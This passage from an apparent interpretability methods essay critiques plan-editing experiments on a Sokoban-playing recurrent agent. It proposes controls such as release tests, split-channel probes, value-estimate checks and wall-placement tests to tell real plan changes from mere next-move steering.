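This can favour the trained vector. Suppose each edited step has a 2% chance of making the agent leave the level unsolvable, with either vector. The trained vector puts the agent on the long route after three edits, when 0.98³, or 94%, of the levels remain solvable. A random vector does so on half of the levels, but only after 30 edits, when 0.98³⁰, or 55%, remain solvable. Its recorded success rate is therefore 27%, whereas it would have been 47% with only the damage from three edits. The rule lowers the baseline by 20 points even though both vectors do the same damage per edit.

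The bias can also go the other way. If each edit with a random vector has a 3% chance of making the agent take the long route, three edits succeed 9% of the time and 30 edits succeed 60% of the time. The extra edits then make the baseline too high. Without a record of how many edits each vector received, readers can't tell which bias was larger in the published results.

In the Cutoff levels, the edits stopped when the agent pushed the box at the corridor entrance, whether in the right or wrong direction. This rule is fairer because failure usually ends the edits too. But one vector may still delay the agent longer than another, which would make the edit schedules unequal, and delay alone helps the agent solve these levels.

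Copying the main edit's schedule level by level, as suggested earlier, makes the number of edits equal. But after a few steps the agents may be in different places, so a scheduled edit that still makes sense for one may be out of date for another.

Holding the agent still until all editing has stopped, as in the release test, avoids this problem. The board is then the same under every edit, and the agent's actions cannot affect how many edits it receives.

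### Which comparisons the published studies include

In the table below, "no" means that the paper's main text describes no such edit. For Bush and colleagues, it also means that their appendix on interventions describes none.

| Comparison edit | Explanation it can exclude | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of similar length | Any disturbance of that length changes the route | Yes, with five random probes | No | No |
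| Random directions from natural activations, without plan readings | Any disturbance of a natural kind changes the route | No | No | No |
| True plan vector at wrong squares | The vector works wherever it is added | No | No | No |
| Wrong direction at the right square | Any edit at that square changes the route, or weakening the old direction is enough | No | Partly: three directions, but no breakdown of the resulting moves | Unclear from the scoring rule |
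| NEVER part only | The written direction does all the work | Yes, in plots | No | No |
| Directional part only | Blocking the short route does all the work | Yes, in plots | No | No |
| Forced first move without an edit | One changed move is enough | No | No | No |
| Same number of other channels | Changing that many channels is enough | No | No | For erasing channels, but not for writing a new direction |

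## Testing whether the agent acts on the edited plan

The highest success rates for edits to these agents, 99.7% and 98.9%, come from editing channels that hold only the next move. An experimenter can therefore control the agent almost perfectly without editing its plan, so even a reliable change in the agent's moves does not by itself show that it acts on an edited plan. Stronger evidence requires tests that an edit to the plan should pass but an edit to only the next move should fail.

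### From the plan to the next move

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced how their network turns a plan into a move:

1. The box-movement channels hold routes from boxes to targets.
2. The agent-movement channels copy those routes, shifted to the squares where the agent will stand, and add the walks to the boxes.
3. Four channels in layer 3, one for each direction, pick out the part of the agent's path at the square where it is standing now.
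4. The network takes the highest value in each of these four channels and copies it to every square of a matching channel, which the policy network reads.

In the third stage, the network has to isolate one square from a whole path. Some gates subtract the box-movement channels from the agent-movement channels, which leaves activation only at the agent's square. Another channel marks the agent's position at the first tick and strengthens the signal there. The agent-movement channels for each direction also weaken the next-action channels for the other three directions.

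An edit at the third or fourth stage overwrites the result of this computation but leaves the plan that led to it unchanged. The same edit would work in a network with no plan, because any network that chooses among four moves has to represent its choice somewhere just before the output, and overwriting that choice changes the move. The 99.7% score confirms that the researchers found where the choice is represented, but it is not evidence of how the network arrived at it.

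An experimenter could easily include the next-action channels in a plan edit by accident. The paper's list of channels by direction has 18 under agent movement, but eight of them are next-action channels, which also appear under their own heading. Only the other ten belong to the agent-movement group that scored 53.2%. Editing all 18 would probably produce a much higher score, but the increase would come from the next-action channels rather than the plan.

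Next-action edits are still useful for checking the tests. They change the move almost every time, so if they also pass a test meant to detect planning, the test is faulty. For this check, the experimenter should change only the copy of h that the policy reads. Layer 3's h also feeds layer 1 at the next tick, so an edit to the recurrent state could disturb the plan.

### Does the plan change where nothing was written?

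As in the release test, the most useful readings come from unedited squares, because a change there requires the network to compute something new. An edit that only biases the next move should leave those readings unchanged, at least until the agent moves.

Bush and colleagues give examples of such a change from both sets of shortcut levels. They used a probe to decode the plan from layer 3 after four steps, with and without the edit. The decoded plan followed the short route without the edit and the long route with it, although the researchers had written a direction at only one square of the long route.

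The researchers selected these examples and don't report how often the decoded plan changed in this way. The edit was still marking the short route as NEVER, so the missing arrows there show only that the edit was present. The agent had also already taken four steps. If it was on the long path by then, a network that planned afresh from the new position might produce the same arrows.

Holding the agent still removes the second problem. An experimenter could then count the unedited squares on the long route that show the right direction, and subtract the same count for an unedited run of equal length. Reporting this difference by distance from the edited square would show how far the new plan had spread.

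A change to the plan should take time to spread, because the 3×3 kernels can carry it at most three squares per tick. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans reach 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target. The text gives the time as four steps, but the figure it cites shows the fourth tick, which would mean about two squares per tick. A change that reaches a distant square faster than three squares per tick must have travelled through the board-wide averages that each layer receives, and could be a general disturbance instead of a growing route.

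The agent's behaviour in the Cutoff levels provides similar evidence. After the agent-only edit in layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box at the corridor entrance out of the way, although the edit included nothing about that box.

The edit may instead have helped only by delaying the agent, and comparing corridors of different lengths could show which explanation is right. In a related set of levels, Bush and colleagues used corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels at each length, presumably because its plan had to extend backward from the far end. An edit that supplies the result of that search at the entrance should work about equally well at every length, whereas one that only delays the agent by a step would work mainly on the shorter corridors. The Cutoff levels already have corridors of different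 lengths, so the existing results could be broken down by length to test this.

### Reading the plan without the edit vector

Suppose an experimenter adds αw to the activations g and then reads them with a different probe v. The reading changes at once by

    v · (g + αw) − v · g = α(v · w)

If v and w are nearly the same vector, the second probe gives the same reading as the first. Probes trained on the same data in different runs are nearly identical, so changing the random seed does not make the second reading independent.

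An edit made with one probe does not immediately change another probe's reading if the two probes use different channels. An experimenter could train one probe on 16 of a layer's 32 channels and another on the remaining 16, then edit with the first and read with the second. If the new direction later appears in the second probe's reading, the network's own computation must have produced it. Both probes would first need a good F1 on unedited play, since half the channels may not hold enough of the plan.

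The same check is possible without probes in the Taufeeque network. The experimenter could write a push to the right into the four box-right channels in layers 1 and 2, then watch the other two, L2H9 and L2H15 in layer 3, over the next ticks. The edit is less likely to succeed this way because those two channels still contain the old plan when it begins. If it fails, the experimenter can repeat it in all six channels and rely on readings from unedited squares.

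Even an independent reading at the edited square is fairly weak evidence that the agent is planning with the edited entry, because the channels are partly copies of one another and a network can copy an entry from layer to layer without using it to plan. A route that grows from the entry, turns at walls and ends at a target is better evidence, because it is much harder to explain as copying.

The network's estimate of future reward could provide a measurement that doesn't need a probe or a channel label. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict this estimate almost perfectly from each channel's average activation over the board. They think the probe was in effect counting the squares the agent would step on. If so, a longer plan should lower the estimate by a predictable amount.

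For a level with one box left, a plan of n steps has the value

    V(n) = 11 · 0.97^(n−1) − 0.1 · (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97^(n−1))

The 11 points are the reward for placing the last box and finishing the level, 0.1 is the penalty per step, and 0.97 is the discount that training applied to later rewards. For a plan of 10 steps, V is about 7.5. Making the plan 2, 4 or 8 steps longer lowers V by about 0.6, 1.2 or 2.3.

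A disturbed network might also lower its value estimate, but probably not in proportion to the length of the edited route. The experimenter should read the estimate after the editing has stopped, because it is computed directly from layer 3's h and an ongoing edit could shift it directly. The agent should stay still until then, because moving also changes the estimate.

### Does the change wait until the agent arrives?

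A plan entry for a distant square should not affect the agent's moves until that square matters. The published experiments provide little evidence about this. Both experiments on the Taufeeque network scored only the next move. In the Box-Shortcut levels, the agent may have to walk before its first push, but Bush and colleagues report only whether it solved the level by the long route, not when its moves first departed from the old plan.

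The test needs a level in which the old and new plans begin with the same moves. For example, the agent pushes a box along a passage to a junction, then pushes it up under the old plan or down under the new one. If the experimenter writes "push down" at the junction before the agent sets off, the agent should make the same moves as in the unedited run until the box reaches the junction, then walk round to the upper side of the box and push it down.

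The exact timing makes success hard to achieve by accident. Suppose that a disruptive edit changes the agent's move with probability q at every step, and that the two plans share k steps. The chance that the first change comes immediately after the shared part is

    (1 − q)^k · q

This is highest when q = 1/(k + 1), so with eight shared steps it cannot exceed 4.3%. In practice, a disturbance may be more likely to change the move at a junction, where the network was closer to choosing differently. Writing another direction at the same square would show whether the agent follows the written direction or is merely easy to disturb there.

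An edit to the next-action channels can't pass this test. Those channels don't encode later moves, so the edit either changes the agent's move immediately or has no effect.

If the junction is more than about ten steps away, the experimenter can run a further check by writing the new push only to the long-term channels and removing the old push from both the long-term and short-term channels. As the agent approaches the junction, the new push should move into the short-term channels, as later pushes do in unedited play.

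A negative result is less informative, because the entry might fade before the box reaches the junction, or the network might find a better route. If a single edit fails, the experimenter can repeat it until shortly before the box gets there. Success would then show that the entry has a delayed and local effect, but the release test would still be needed to show whether the network can maintain the entry by itself.

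### Blocking the route the agent is meant to follow

A plan also makes the agent sensitive to changes on squares it has not yet reached. If a wall appears on its planned route, the agent should look for another route before reaching it, but it should carry on if the wall is on a route it does not plan to use.

Bush and colleagues tested the unedited agent in five examples by adding a wall after the first step to block the planned route of a box. Each time, the agent formed another route for the box within the six steps shown. In one case, it replaced a straight push down with a route that went right, down, left and then up.

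The agent was less reliable in the removed-wall examples, where it took the new shortcut in three of five cases. In one failure, it kept a plan to push a box right, up, left and down, although it could now have pushed the box left and then up. The difference makes sense because the old plan still works after a wall is removed, but not after one is added in its way.

An edited plan should only have to meet the same standard as a natural one. If the agent ignores a new shortcut after an edit, that isn't evidence of a faulty edit, because the unedited agent sometimes ignores one too. But ten selected examples are a poor benchmark. Even if they were a random sample, five successes in five would be compatible with a true rate from 48% to 100%, and three in five with a rate from 15% to 95%. Anyone testing edited plans will first have to measure both rates on a larger set of levels.

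The most informative version of this test for an edited plan uses two separate runs. After the editing has stopped, the experimenter puts a wall on the new route in one run and on the old route in the other. An agent with the new plan should respond to the wall on the new route and ignore the wall on the old one, while the unedited agent should do the opposite. A general disturbance might make the agent more or less responsive to walls, but it is unlikely to reverse which wall the agent responds to.

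The timing of the agent's response also matters, because even an agent without a plan will turn round when it reaches a wall. Experimenters can distinguish an agent that changes course early from one that runs into the wall by placing the wall several squares ahead and recording both the decoded plan and the moves.

### Predicting a mistake

If an edit leads a capable agent to a good alternative route, the agent's ordinary skill partly explains the result, because almost anything that keeps it off its first route may be enough to make it find another. A result favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it occurs more often when that explanation is true.

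A specific mistake after an edit is stronger evidence that the agent acts on the edited plan, because the agent's skill would normally prevent it. The best example is the backtracking experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), who made the network plan a route through a wall.

On the 20×20 level, the negative value at the wall spread back along the route to a fork, where a different branch could then grow and reach the box. If the negative value causes this retreat, making it positive should leave the network with the impossible route, and it did. A network that was merely disturbed would be unlikely to fail in this way.

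Across 512 levels, the same intervention kept the neighbouring plan entry from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The test included only moments when the entry lost more than half its strength in one step without the edit, so the baseline rate is zero by selection.

But the edit removes a negative signal and also adds a positive one of the same size, which the network's ordinary route-building could use to sustain the neighbouring entry. Setting the value to zero would only remove the negative signal. If the entries then kept their strength nearly as often, the backtracking explanation would be much more secure.

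These successes are also internal, because the score measures whether an activation stayed high, not whether the agent tried to push a box through a wall. The original policy network can't run on the 20×20 board because it accepts only 10×10 inputs, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that agrees with its choices 77.9% of the time. The experiment could be repeated on a 10×10 level to test behaviour. If the agent acts on the edited plan, it should push the box along the false route until the box meets the wall.

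### A new plan or a new goal

An agent that pushes a box to the same target by another route has changed its plan but kept its goal. All the successful route edits described so far are of this kind. They show that an experimenter can influence how the agent pursues its goal, but not whether an experimenter can also change the goal.

Sending a box to a different target does not change the goal either, which is still to have every box on a target. The unedited agent often reassigns boxes this way. Bush and colleagues show five examples in which it first planned to push two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them.

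Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) made the closest published attempt to edit the destination, using a next-target probe, but their edits rarely had the intended effect. This doesn't show that destinations are hard to change, because the researchers edited only the current square and the real targets remained visible.

That visibility is a general obstacle. In the Taufeeque network, the encoder starts routes near the targets it detects, partly through direct connections to the path channels. If an experimenter writes a false target into the channels that mark targets, the observation still contains the real targets at every tick. Putting a false target in the input image instead would avoid this conflict, but it would change only where the network locates a target. The agent would still have the goal of putting boxes on targets. To show that an edit changed this goal, an experimenter would need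 to see the agent pursue a different aim on many boards, by whatever route was open.

An experiment can vary position and destination separately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers copied activations from runs in which they had moved either the agent or its goal, using only cases where the two runs had no best action in common. The copied activations never changed the model's action in 456 runs, so the true rate is probably below 0.7% if the runs were independent. However, the researchers changed one layer at a time, so the other layers may have kept the original information, much as copies of a plan can survive in unedited layers of a DRC.

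In 144 further runs of their control, the action was supposed to stay the same, and it always did. But the copied activations had no effect anywhere, so this stability can't show that the effect is specific. Similarly, in the Sokoban wall tests, ignoring a wall on the old route is evidence for a new plan only if the agent also responds to a wall on the new route.

### One experiment with four explanations

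A single level can combine these tests. In this level, three boxes are already on their targets, and the agent needs eight steps to push the fourth through a narrow passage to a junction. From there, an upper and a lower route of equal length lead to the last target. The unedited agent reliably takes the upper route.

The experimenter holds the agent still for four steps and writes "push down" in place of "push up" at the junction only. After ten more steps without edits, the experimenter reads the plan on the lower route, saves the whole state, and continues from it four times:

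- with the board unchanged;
- with a wall on the lower route, three squares beyond the junction;
- with a wall on the upper route;
- with the target moved to a place that the box can reach only by the upper route.

After each change to the board, the agent stays still for another five steps, so that it has time to plan again. It then plays without further edits. The predictions differ according to what the edit did:

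| Test | It pushed only the next move | It left an instruction at the junction | It produced a new plan for the same target | It changed the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at unedited squares | Upper route | Upper route | Lower route, complete | Route to another square |
| Board unchanged | Box goes up | Box goes down at the junction | Box goes down and on to the target | Box goes to the other square |
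| Wall on lower route | Box goes up | Box goes down into the dead end | Plan changes, and box goes up | Agent looks for another way to the other square |
| Wall on upper route | Plan changes, and box goes down | Plan changes, and box goes down | Plan stays the same, and box goes down | Plan stays the same |
| Target moved | Box goes up | Box goes down, away from the target | Plan changes, and box goes up | Agent ignores the move |

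No single row separates all four explanations. For example, with a wall on the lower route, the box goes up whether the edit changed the plan or only influenced the next move. These two explanations differ on the unchanged board, where the box goes down only if the plan changed.

The column for an instruction at the junction contains two predicted mistakes, pushing the box into a dead end and pushing it away from a target that has moved. An agent that makes either mistake is obeying the edited entry without using it in a plan. In an ordinary steering experiment, this obedience is the result most likely to be mistaken for planning, because on the unchanged board the agent would push the box down, plan the rest of the lower route from there and solve the level.

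As in the release test, the experimenter also needs a version in which a temporary wall makes the agent form the lower plan without an edit. Here the wall blocks the upper route during the first four steps. An edited plan can't be expected to exceed the rates in this version. If the agent abandons a blocked lower route in 70% of levels when it formed the plan itself, a rate of 65% after an edit is close to full success.

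If the agent always takes its highest-scoring move, the continuations of one level differ only because of the board. The experimenter can therefore compare each level's whole pattern with the columns of the table instead of averaging each row over all levels. If half the levels showed a new plan and half showed no effect, averaging would make the edit look uniformly weak. In levels that match none of the columns, the edit probably disrupted the agent, and the experimenter should report how many there were.
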